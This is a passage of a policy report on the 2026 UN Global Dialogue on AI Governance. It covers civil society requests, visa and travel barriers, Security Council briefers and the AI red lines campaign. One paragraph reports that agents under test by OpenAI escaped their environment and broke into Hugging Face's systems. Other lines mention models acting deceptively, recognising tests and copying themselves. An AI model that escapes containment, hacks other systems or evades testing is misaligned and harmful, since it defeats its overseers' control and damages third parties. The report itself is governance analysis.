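The co-chairs granted the requests that took little control away from them. They could put the submissions on a website without answering them. A report on what happened to each proposal would have required them to give reasons, and a liaison would have brought an outsider into the drafting. The stakeholder co-leads were a real concession to outside participation, but they were already in the draft note, so they were not a result of the letter.

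The request for a proper report was probably the most important of these. *Governing AI Together* records that participants at the 8 July meeting thought the UN had created places for exchange but had not been open about how stakeholders' input affects the results. They also wanted clearer criteria for selecting people. Without such a report, an organisation cannot tell whether its proposal was unpopular, badly explained or unread, and so cannot do better next time.

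### What five coalitions asked for in July

On 31 July five civil society coalitions published a joint read-out of the Dialogue, with proposals for the co-chairs' summary. The coalitions were MAP-AI, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and civil society groups from the Gender in Digital Coalition. The Global Network Initiative published the text. In it, the coalitions thank the co-chairs for their "careful stewardship" but say that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and stakeholders had few opportunities to talk directly to each other.

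The coalitions wanted the summary to adopt the precautionary approach as a baseline and to state that international law, including human rights law, already applies to AI. They also wanted it to call for human rights assessments before companies deploy their systems, cooperation on legal liability, and bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses, including systems that would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AI safety groups share the concern about weapons, so allying with the digital rights coalitions could be a practical way to get their own points to the co-chairs.

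The coalitions got part of what they wanted in the third convergence. It covers the whole life cycle of AI systems, as they had asked, but "must be considered" is much weaker than a statement that the law already applies. The four points do not mention precaution, liability or bans. Hickok and colleagues, whose organisations run MAP-AI, count the prominence of human rights as one of the Dialogue's two main successes and note that civil society had championed it. Their case is reasonable, given how many governments left the subject out of their statements. But human rights was in resolution 79/325 and in the draft themes before the consultation had ended, and the EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke up for it in Geneva.

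The read-out also contains nine requests about procedure, most of them for 2027. The coalitions want the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, keep holding regional and online consultations, and help participants get visas. They also ask the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some speakers in Geneva learned very late that they had been given or had lost a place. They also want a way for people who attend but don't get to speak to contribute. None of this requires a decision by states, so the co-chairs and their staff could agree to nearly all of it themselves.

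### The second Dialogue and the talks between governments

The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as the new co-chairs on 16 October 2026. They have six and a half months to prepare the meeting of 3–4 May 2027 in New York, which will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that the Scientific Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

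The first co-chairs published their draft themes 96 days before the meeting. If their successors keep the same interval, they will publish theirs on about 27 January 2027. An organisation that wants to change the themes should write to the new co-chairs by early January rather than wait for a form.

The more important work in 2027 will happen in the new co-chairs' consultations on "common understandings", before the review of the Global Digital Compact. Hickok and colleagues call these consultations "intergovernmental", which means that stakeholders will not be in the talks, and there is no rule on how the co-chairs should take stakeholders' contributions into account. More than 1,000 outside organisations could attend the Geneva meeting, which produced no binding or negotiated outcome. They will have to rely on the co-chairs and friendly delegations to speak for them in the consultations,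 where governments will try to agree on a text.

A safety group that wants the text to mention independent testing of advanced models therefore needs a government to propose the wording, and probably several others to defend it. Governments ranked capacity-building first, so the group would do well to present testing as something poorer countries lack. A country that cannot examine the AI systems it buys from abroad has a capacity problem as well as a safety problem. The Panel's findings on how developers test their own models would support this argument.

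The talks may also become more urgent. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The common understandings would be an obvious starting point, since governments are due to discuss them over the same period. But the Dialogue has no power to negotiate such a framework, and the United States, which voted against the Panel's members, would probably not welcome independent oversight by the UN. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

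## What it takes to attend in Geneva and New York

Groups that want to influence the 2027 talks will have to persuade governments, and many of those conversations will take place in New York. A confirmed registration lets an organisation into the meeting, but its staff still have to pay for the trip, get a visa and find out about each deadline in time. A technology company or a well-funded institute in London can manage this without much trouble, but a small group in a poorer country may find it harder than getting admitted.

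### What two trips cost

An imaginary NGO in Nairobi has two employees, both Kenyan, who test how AI models behave in Swahili. They want to attend the whole Geneva week of 6–10 July 2026 and the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with two extra days there to meet diplomats. The flight prices below and the $400 a day for a hotel, meals and local transport are assumptions. The UN revises the daily allowance for its own travellers every month, so any fixed figure is rough.

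| Cost per person | Geneva | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight (assumed) | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Living costs (assumed) | $2,400 for six nights | $1,600 for four nights |
| Visa | About $105 | $435 |
| Total | $3,505 | $3,535 |

Kenyans need a Schengen visa to attend in Geneva, which costs €90. For New York, they pay $185 to apply for an American visa, whether or not they get it, and successful applicants also pay a $250 "visa integrity fee". Boston University's *Visa Integrity Fee* (2026) says some consulates had reportedly begun to collect this fee by May. Travellers who obey the visa rules can in theory get the $250 back, but Boston University notes that the US government is still working out how to refund it.

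Sending both people on both trips would cost about $14,000. If the NGO has $100,000 a year, that is 14% of its budget. The office would also be empty for two working weeks.

They could save $2,400 by leaving Geneva after three nights, but they would miss most of the AI for Good summit. According to ITU, people registered for the Dialogue could get a free pass to the summit. Sending one person would halve the bill, but that person would have to choose between the simultaneous discussions on safety and human rights.

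### Getting an American visa

Visas may be a bigger problem than money for attending in New York. The United States refused 68% of Kenyans who applied for visitor visas in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 63% a year earlier, according to the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. If that rate applied independently to each of the two employees, the chance that both got visas would be 10%, that only one did 43%, and that neither did 47%.

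Their chances of getting visas are probably better than the rate suggests, because it covers tourists and people visiting relatives as well as professionals with a salary and a UN meeting to attend. Two colleagues with nearly identical visa applications are also likely to get the same decision. Still, they would be unwise to buy tickets before they have visas, and late tickets usually cost more.

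Citizens of 50 countries, 30 of them African, must leave a deposit with the US government before they can receive a visitor visa. The deposit is $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, according to the State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026). Kenya was not on the list in October 2026, but Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia were. The United States has also partly suspended visitor visas for 14 of the African countries on the list, according to the Africa.com news article *America's Visa Bond Becomes Permanent on August 3* (2026).

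| Nationality | Visitor visas refused, 2025 | Deposit | Partial suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 74% | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | 68% | No | No |
| Uganda | 58% | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | 54% | Yes | No |
| India | 22% | No | No |

The deposit depends on the traveller's passport, not on where she applies. If one of the two employees were Ugandan, the NGO would probably have to deposit $15,000, the usual amount, which is more than both trips cost for both people. She would get the money back after leaving on time, but without interest. During the pilot scheme, officials asked for deposits in about 20,000 cases, and nearly half of those applicants did not pay. Visitor visas issued to citizens of the countries in the scheme fell by 83% in ten months, though suspensions and other restrictions probably caused part of that fall. Lee (2026), in *US to make visa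 bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries*, reports that the final rule also abolished the lowest deposit, $5,000.

How hard it is to get a visa also depends on where the applicant lives. The United States has cut its visa processing sites in Africa from nearly 50 to 20 (Diarra, 2026, *Washington's Visa Hub Overhaul Makes East Africans Pay for "efficiency"*). Applicants who have lost their nearest site may have to fly to another country for an interview.

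Recent field work can also keep employees out of the United States. In July 2026, because of Ebola, the country was barring foreigners who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to *Trump's Ebola Travel Ban Strands Americans in Kenya* (2026). If that rule is still in force next spring, Nairobi employees who visit partners in Kampala after 11 April could be refused entry.

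At some consulates, applicants can pay $750 for an interview within ten business days. The State Department set this scheme to end on 31 December 2026. If it is available in Nairobi, the Nairobi group would have to use it by then, more than four months before the Dialogue. All these rules could change again before May.

### What the host country has agreed to

Under section 11 of the 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the United States and the UN, American authorities may not impede certain people's travel to UN headquarters in New York. These people include representatives of NGOs with consultative status and "other persons invited" by the UN on official business. Under section 13, the United States must grant them any visas they need, free of charge and as promptly as possible.

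Consultative status therefore helps with visas as well as speaking rights. Section 11 explicitly covers accredited NGOs, but an unaccredited NGO has to argue that the UN invited it, and a consular officer may not accept confirmation of registration for an open conference as proof. The Dialogue's secretariat could help at almost no cost by sending every confirmed participant a personal letter of invitation that cites section 11.

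American rules also provide a separate visa for these travellers, the C-2. Consulates may issue it on request, and it can limit the holder to the area around UN headquarters. The deposit applies only to ordinary visitor visas, so C-2 applicants should not have to pay it. The partial suspension, as Africa.com describes it, also concerns visitor visas. A large NGO with a New York office will know about the C-2, but two engineers in Nairobi probably won't, and may apply for an ordinary visitor visa because the website offers that first.

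The agreement is still a weak guarantee for an individual. Congress reserved the right to protect national security and to control who enters the rest of the country when it approved the agreement. The agreement provides for arbitration between the UN and the United States, but a rejected applicant cannot start it. In 2025 the United States denied visas even to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his officials before the General Assembly's annual debate, so he had to speak by video.

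### Deadlines, languages and knowing the system

Before the Geneva meeting, an organisation had to send its written submission by 30 April, ask to speak by 28 May, offer any project for the UN's online showcase by 23 June and register by 25 June. There were also separate calls for travel support and for people to lead discussions. Each involved a different form. The deadline for asking to speak was noon in New York, which is 7 p.m. in Nairobi.

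Anyone who needed a visa could not safely wait until the last deadline, because registration closed 11 days before the meeting and a Schengen application normally takes up to 15 days. A Swiss researcher could decide in late June to go, but a Kenyan researcher had to decide weeks earlier, before she knew the final programme or whether she would be allowed to speak.

The programme was settled late. The Internet Society's event notice, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), lists no speakers for the discussions on safety and human rights. Diana Mosquera, who runs the Ecuadorian organisation Diversa, writes in *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (2026) that she spoke on the panel about AI's opportunities and implications, but she is not among the dozen panellists the notice lists for that session. The organisers may have added her after the Internet Society copied the programme.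 Five civil society coalitions later asked for clearer confirmation of speakers, but did not say how many people had been affected.

In April, 32 organisations asked for background documents at least seven working days before each meeting, and for key documents in the UN's official languages. Seven working days is enough time to read a paper and prepare a three-minute statement, but not to consult members in several countries or translate anything.

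The Nairobi group's one advantage is language, because its staff work in English. French and Spanish are also official UN languages, but Portuguese is not, so a group in Mozambique has to do everything in a foreign language. Official status does not help much outside the formal sessions, because delegates have no interpreters for informal conversations, such as those over lunch.

### Who was missing

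Published figures do not show which regions or sectors these barriers kept out of the Geneva meeting. The United Nations gives totals for participants, government delegations and stakeholder organisations, but does not divide them by region or sector. The co-chairs' lower total, which the Global Network Initiative reported, has no breakdown either. More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa. If the UN also published attendance by region, readers could see how much each region's participation dropped between the written submissions and the meeting.

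The totals show that 30 of the 193 member states sent no delegation, so even some governments did not find the trip possible or worthwhile.

The African speakers on the programme include Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and the heads of two Nairobi technology companies, Kate Kallot of Amini AI and Shikoh Gitau of Qhala. But officials and company founders travel for work anyway, and organisers already know them. A speaker list can therefore be balanced by nationality even when small non-profits from the same countries are missing.

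Visa refusals are even harder to count. The five coalitions asked the secretariat to help people from developing countries get visas, which suggests their members had had trouble. MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) made the same request in March because the Dialogue was moving to New York. Neither document reports how many people Switzerland refused. The UN counts those who arrive, so rejected applicants tend to go unrecorded. The secretariat could fix this by asking everyone who registered but did not come why they were absent.

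### Watching from home

Remote access is the cheapest remedy, and in Geneva it worked well for people who only wanted to listen. The UN streamed most of the main sessions on its web channel. The Internet Society's notice lists ten side events on Zoom, at least two of them about AI safety. One, on safety and security capacity in developing countries, began at 7 p.m. Nairobi time, a reasonable hour to join from home.

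But people watching the discussion on safe AI by stream could not ask a question or correct a minister who misunderstood a test. Mosquera writes that the richest exchanges often took place at side events, where people could sit at small tables and look closely at each other's projects. She attended as a speaker, so her account deserves some weight, and it agrees with how UN talks usually go. In the weapons talks, for example, states settled the final wording in private. Remote participants also miss informal conversations, such as when a delegate mentions in the coffee queue that her government is looking for a sentence on testing.

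Time zones limit who can watch. The discussion on safe AI ran from 9 a.m. to noon in Geneva, which was late morning in Nairobi but 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. in Quito. In New York, the UN's usual hours of 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. will be 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in Nairobi, and still later in Asia. The 32 organisations asked the UN to take account of time zones and offer low-bandwidth options in the consultations before the meeting. Organisers can repeat a consultation session at another hour, but not a ministerial debate.

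NGO applicants in New York have already lost their question-and-answer hour to the UN's shortage of cash, which could also make remote access worse. Interpretation and live streaming need UN staff and equipment, so they are obvious places to save money. Side events on Zoom should be safer because outside organisations run them. Cuts to interpretation and streaming would most hurt people who cannot afford to travel.

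### Meeting closer to home

Regional consultations avoid most of the cost and the American visa rules. The co-chairs held some before the Geneva meeting. MAP-AI suggested attaching them to conferences that people in developing countries already attend, so that they wouldn't need a separate regional flight. The 32 organisations also proposed national consultations.

These meetings are useful for collecting views early, while the themes are still open. They are much less useful once governments start working on a text, because a point made in Addis Ababa in January reaches New York only if someone records it and someone else repeats it. The 32 organisations and MAP-AI both asked the UN to explain how it uses such input, but participants still cannot trace what happens to theirs.

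The Nairobi group has a cheaper option that many others lack. Its own foreign ministry is across town, and it can meet Kenya's envoy who works on AI for the price of a taxi. Kenya can propose wording in talks that are closed to NGOs. This works only if the government is interested. A group that has criticised its government's use of AI may find it harder to get a meeting at the ministry than to get into the United States.

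### Paying people to come

The UN helped some people travel to Geneva, with money or services from the ASEAN Foundation, the German political foundations FES and Heinrich Böll, and Slovakia's foreign ministry. In its own account, the UN names these donors but doesn't say how many people they supported.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* paid for flights, airport transport and up to three nights in Geneva, and helped with registration. Applicants had to live in a country that receives development aid and apply to both the UN and the foundation. The fellowship would have covered the flight and half of the nights for one of the Nairobi employees. The foundation did not mention visa fees or the cost of attending in New York in its offer, although it hoped its fellows would stay involved until the New York meeting.

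Private donors also have their own priorities. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, asked for input on issues important to the "global green movement", such as ecology, labour and conflict. Technologists could apply, but an engineer who studies how models evade safety tests would have had to explain how that work fit these priorities. Another non-profit, Globethics, brought 14 fellows to the Geneva week, according to *Civil Society Takes Its Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Globethics, 2026). Programmes of this size help a few people attend but do little to change the make-up of a meeting of 3,000.

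The 32 organisations pointed to the Internet Governance Forum's trust fund as a model. The forum has experience, having met every year since 2006, but the fund depends on voluntary contributions. For the 2024 meeting in Riyadh, the forum offered only "limited support" to people from developing countries, according to a notice reposted in Opportunities for Youth's *IGF 2024 Call for Travel Support* (2024). Travel grants also don't help campaigners who think it is unsafe to enter the host country. The organisations seem to have had this in mind when they asked the UN to consider safety and immigration rules in choosing where to meet.

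Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the Geneva discussion on safe AI, want a dedicated trust fund like that of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. It would pay for poorly funded governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Based on the Nairobi example, sending 100 people to one meeting would cost about $350,000, a small sum for the governments and companies that say they want wider participation. A permanent fund could also announce its support months ahead, so people have time to apply for visas.

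The IPCC is an imperfect model, though, because its fund mainly helps scientists and government representatives from developing countries, while observer organisations generally pay their own way. A fund that copied it closely would pay for a Kenyan official to travel to New York, but not for someone from a Nairobi NGO. The new fund would need a rule reserving part of the money for non-profits, and someone other than the governments those groups criticise to choose the recipients.

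A travel fund would also need to deal with visas. American rules let a third party pay a traveller's visa deposit and receive the refund, so the fund could do this for Ugandan or Ethiopian delegates. Ten deposits of $15,000 would tie up $150,000, most of which should come back. Travel money won't help people whose countries face visa suspensions or whom a consular officer refuses. The UN could include more of them by holding the Dialogue in a city they can enter, and it already has a headquarters in Nairobi.

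## Speaking by invitation and the campaign for AI red lines

People who followed the Geneva discussion on safe AI from home could listen but not speak. In September 2026, two heads of AI companies addressed the UN Security Council by video link because they had been invited. Invited speakers do not need to get accredited or fill in the forms, and sometimes they do not need to travel. A state, the Secretary-General or the host of a private event can invite anyone, and there is no procedure for requesting an invitation.

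### How the Security Council chooses its speakers

The Security Council has 15 member states, and a different one presides each month. The president can hold a "signature event" on a subject it cares about, as South Korea did with AI in September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The president writes a concept paper and proposes outside speakers, known as briefers. Rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure lets members invite anyone they consider competent to supply information.

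Other members can object to an invitation. In 2025 nobody did, and the president admitted the participants in one sentence, according to the United Nations transcript. If a member had objected, the Council could have voted. Invitations are procedural, so nine votes are enough and the permanent members have no veto. A single government therefore has less formal power to exclude a speaker from the Security Council than from the cyber security talks. But presidents usually consult the other members first, so a controversial speaker can be dropped before anyone outside the Council hears of the proposal.

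Members also hold informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which any member can host with speakers of its choice. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two on AI. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held one on trustworthy AI in April 2025.

### Who has briefed the Council on AI

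The Council held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and 23 September 2026. Besides UN officials, these people briefed it:

| Meeting | President | Briefer | Employer | Employer's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark | Anthropic | United States |
| | | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun | Meta | United States |
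| | | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | United States |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and LawZero | Canada |
| | | Yejin Choi | Stanford University | United States |
| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio | As above, now also co-chair of the Scientific Panel | Canada |
| | | Sam Altman | OpenAI | United States |
| | | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | United States |
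| | | Clément Delangue | Hugging Face | United States |

Seven of the nine people work for American companies or universities, and five of the nine work for companies. Nobody on the list works in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Europe. The list includes no digital rights groups, internet bodies or organisations that test other people's models, such as METR. The only AI safety group is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to design safer AI.

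No Chinese company is on the list either, although two were reportedly invited. The day before the 2026 meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would speak. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, also named Moonshot. But a French official named only the four speakers in the table, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting names the same four. A Chinese state news agency would hardly have left out two Chinese companies, so they almost certainly did not speak. It is unclear whether they declined or France changed its plans.

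Presidents also seem to favour people with a link to their own country. Clark is British, Choi was born in South Korea, Delangue is French, and both speakers invited by the United States worked there. Four meetings are too few to establish a pattern, but a group that wants to brief the Council would be sensible to start with its own government, if that government has a seat.

### What the speakers asked for in September 2026

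The 2026 meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It followed an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. France had therefore invited the heads of both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

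Bengio asked for the most, including government licensing of frontier AI, which would normally require companies to get permission before building or releasing their most advanced systems. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Scientific Panel may not prescribe policy, so Bengio, its co-chair, could ask for licensing as an invited speaker but not in the Panel's report.

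Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they can give strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This sounds close to licensing, but in Xinhua's account he did not say who would judge the evidence. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. In 2023 he had gone further and proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate.

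Amodei wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This ban would be easy to agree on partly because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. Amodei also proposed ways for states to assess advanced models and verify each other's promises, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that matter for global security. The tests and verification would add more than the ban but would be harder to agree on.

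All four speakers wanted better reporting of incidents. Delangue suggested making companies share complete records of what their agents do, so that outsiders could check a company's version of events. But he also warned against letting science-fiction fears drive decisions. He wanted more open-source AI, though the Panel had written that developers cannot take back a published model. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc.

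The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Russia said that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that dialogue should be between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

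One request did match a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as one of that week's main developments. But the two governments had presumably been working on the deal before anyone briefed the Council, so at most the speakers supported it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is something that AI systems must never do, or that people must never use them for. Three organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025: CeSIA, a French AI safety centre; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, who was not yet co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced it in a speech to the General Assembly, where she too was present by invitation. She spoke at the start of the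 high-level week, when presidents and ministers come to New York.

The text is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories warn that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that such systems may soon become much harder to control. They urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the lines to build on existing agreements and companies' voluntary commitments, and to apply to every provider of advanced AI.

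The call's text does not say what the red lines are, and the campaigners gave examples separately, so signing it commits nobody to a particular ban. This made it easier to sign. Over 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations supported the call at its launch, according to Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025). The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, several other Nobel laureates, former heads of state such as Mary Robinson of Ireland, and a few employees of leading AI companies.

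### A private event during the high-level week

The organisers also needed to reach officials who could act on the call. They did this partly through AI Safety Connect, a series of invitation-only meetings that began in Paris in February 2025. One stated aim of its September meeting in New York was to introduce the red lines call. The UN missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil hosted that meeting with the UN Development Programme, and AI Safety Connect expected about 100 people from governments, UN agencies, AI companies, universities and non-profits.

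The guests had better access to officials than most stakeholders at the Global Dialogue. Finland's foreign minister and Singapore's digital minister spoke, as did senior officials from India and South Korea, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. A group without consultative status can hold such an event if it has the money and the support of one or two missions. The missions give it diplomatic standing, and the organisers decide who speaks.

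The organisers tended to choose people they already knew. The two founders of AI Safety Connect had also founded The Future Society, which helped to organise both the event and the call for red lines. Another organiser was Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio gave one of the two keynote speeches, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the other. Aguirre then discussed red lines with the head of CeSIA and a director of The Future Society, and called the campaign evidence of "a very strong consensus". Such a consensus may exist among people who study AI risks, but a panel of supporters and a list that people choose to sign are weak evidence of it.

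The guest list was more varied in other respects, with speakers from Microsoft, the Chinese cloud company UCloud and Tsinghua University in Beijing. People from American and Chinese organisations discussed safety at the same event. A year later, the Security Council did not bring American and Chinese companies together in this way.

### Where the phrase went next

On 3 July 2026, three days before the Global Dialogue opened, Global Partners Digital announced that it would call for red lines in Geneva. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026) asked governments to commit to red lines, the Scientific Panel to collect evidence for them, and the co-chairs to include them in the official outcome. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

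The four points of convergence in the co-chairs' September summary include no bans. Any mention of bans elsewhere in the summary would show only that someone had raised the idea, not that governments had accepted it. In ten months the phrase "red lines" went from an open letter to a speech by the head of the UN, but it was not part of anything that states were said to agree on.

Guterres's use of the phrase "red lines" may owe less to the campaign than it seems. Digital rights groups were already asking the European Union for red lines on AI in 2021, and Chinese and Western scientists drew up their own list in Beijing in March 2024. He could have taken the phrase from any of them. He had also been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons for years. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that any decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with humans", according to the United Nations'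 *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The campaign probably helped to make "red lines" a familiar label for demands that several people were making anyway.

### What counts as a red line

The label covers very different demands:

| Who | Examples of what they want to prohibit |
|---|---|
| The Global Call's organisers | AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, AI that copies itself without permission, AI that people cannot switch off |
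| Global Partners Digital | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, AI built to manipulate or exploit people |
| Guterres | Weapons that kill without human control, machines deciding to use nuclear weapons |
| Amodei | Using AI to develop biological weapons |

The call's organisers distinguish between uses, which are things people do with AI, and behaviours, which are things an AI system does. Digital rights groups mostly want to ban uses, such as police using software to predict who will commit a crime, even if the software is simple and works as intended. AI safety groups worry more about behaviours, such as a model copying itself to another server, which crosses their red line even if the developer tried hard to prevent it.

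The two kinds of ban need different enforcers with different powers. A court or regulator can enforce a ban on predictive policing by examining what the police are doing. A ban on models copying themselves requires someone to test each model before release, with access to the developer's systems, and some models can recognise when they are being tested. A government could therefore ban social scoring and announce that it supports AI red lines without restricting the most advanced AI companies at all. The European Union has prohibited social scoring, along with some predictive policing and manipulation, since February 2025, but no comparable ban exists on the behaviours that worry safety groups.

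The groups also justify their red lines differently. Global Partners Digital argues that red lines create no new obligations, because human rights law already binds states and companies. The Global Network Initiative reports that at a session in Geneva on 8 July, people from digital rights groups and elsewhere said policymakers should act on harms that groups have already documented rather than wait for scientific consensus. Some thought that scale alone could make a use unacceptable, and gave the example of building enormous data centres. Safety groups usually start from harms that have not happened yet, so they depend much more on scientists to estimate how likely those harms are.

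Still, the lists overlap. Both the call's organisers and Global Partners Digital want to stop mass surveillance, and participants in another session that day wanted developers to have a duty to keep their systems controllable. A joint proposal on these points would be more useful to a sympathetic diplomat than two campaigns with different definitions of "red lines".

### Does repeating the phrase help?

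A government adopts the content of a red line when it accepts a specific prohibition, states who must follow it and allows someone to check compliance. In early December 2026, less than a month before the call's deadline, there was no international agreement of the kind the call demanded.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that repetition still has some value. It says that when states keep using a concept in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports, opposing it becomes politically harder, and it can slowly become part of customary international law. Its example is "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners brought into the weapons talks.

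Customary international law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires, so a speech by Guterres or a letter from Nobel laureates counts for little by itself. It also requires agreement on what the terms mean, and there is no such agreement yet on red lines. The United States, one of the two leading AI powers, also keeps objecting. In 2025 its delegate told the Council that his government would "totally reject" centralised global governance of AI, and described worries about "so-called 'existential risks'" as an obstacle to progress.

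### Whom do the invited speakers represent?

Critics say that invitation favours famous scientists, company heads and well-funded groups from rich countries, and the figures support them. Asia and Africa sent more than half of the written submissions to the Global Dialogue, but only one of the nine people who briefed the Security Council on AI works in Asia, and none works in Africa. Money also affects who can take part. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, while many small groups could not pay for two plane tickets.

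Some of the invited speakers share the concern. Clark told the Council in 2023 that governments could not leave AI "solely to private sector actors", according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Altman said much the same in 2026, that labs in San Francisco alone could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Choi warned in 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, which narrows both the science and the group of people who shape it. A critic could fairly respond that the Council keeps hearing this from people in those same few places.

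Choosing speakers from a narrow group can also exclude useful knowledge. Researchers at the Geneva event of 8 July pointed out that safety work concentrates on what advanced models can do and neglects the conditions in which people use them. In poorer countries, for example, officials may be less able to notice a failure. Someone who has studied these conditions in Dhaka or Lagos could give the Council information that Altman could not.

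Defenders reply that invitations reach people whom open calls miss. The head of OpenAI is unlikely to fill in a form with a 300-word limit, and the open call for the Scientific Panel produced no member from OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet these companies know things about their models that nobody else knows, including what happened in their own tests. In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation lists the lack of structured access to technical expertise as the first of five gaps in the Council's work on AI.

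The two sides are partly arguing about different things, expertise and representation. ECOSOC accepts either as a reason to consult an NGO, but most invited speakers on AI can offer only expertise. Altman and Amodei answer to their boards and investors. Many AI safety groups have funders and staff but no members who could vote out their leaders. Digital rights groups often speak for affected communities, but those communities don't usually elect them. This is a reason to discount any claim these speakers make to represent humanity, though it doesn't make their evidence wrong.

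Company heads also have an interest in how governments see their products. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour he described. That is a good answer about the incidents, but it doesn't settle whether the companies' proposed remedies are right, since a company can be honest about a danger and still prefer rules that suit it.

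The Council's format makes this harder to judge. Briefers speak first, then ministers mostly read prepared statements, so hardly anyone questions a company head about what he has just said. The Council has a more flexible format, the informal interactive dialogue, which it used for AI on 2 September 2026. A president could also invite an independent tester to speak after each company, and a researcher from a country that buys its AI from abroad. Neither step would need a rule change.

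## What research says about participation and outcomes

Political scientists have studied NGOs and experts in international bodies for decades, mostly in environmental, financial and health policy. They know a fair amount about who gets access but much less about whether access changes what states decide, because influence is hard to measure.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Organisations admitted to a UN process often have advantages over those that aren't, such as more money, staff who know the procedures or a friendly government. Any of these could help them even if they were not admitted, so if admitted groups get more of what they want than excluded ones, admission may not be the reason.

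In a 2014 article on the UN climate talks, Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer used data for 1995 to 2005 to study why some countries had more civil society participants than others. Democracy had a strong effect, while the severity of a country's environmental problems explained little. Participation also spread between countries with close ties. The article doesn't cover what participants achieved, but its findings mean that a researcher who links high participation to stronger climate policy may only be comparing democracies with other states.

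A demand may also end up in a text because states wanted it anyway, so a group can be wrongly credited with influence. Its influence can be missed too. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) point out in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* that a group can shape a decision by resisting its opponents. If it stops a clause it considers dangerous, the final text won't show that.

### Three methods and a worked example

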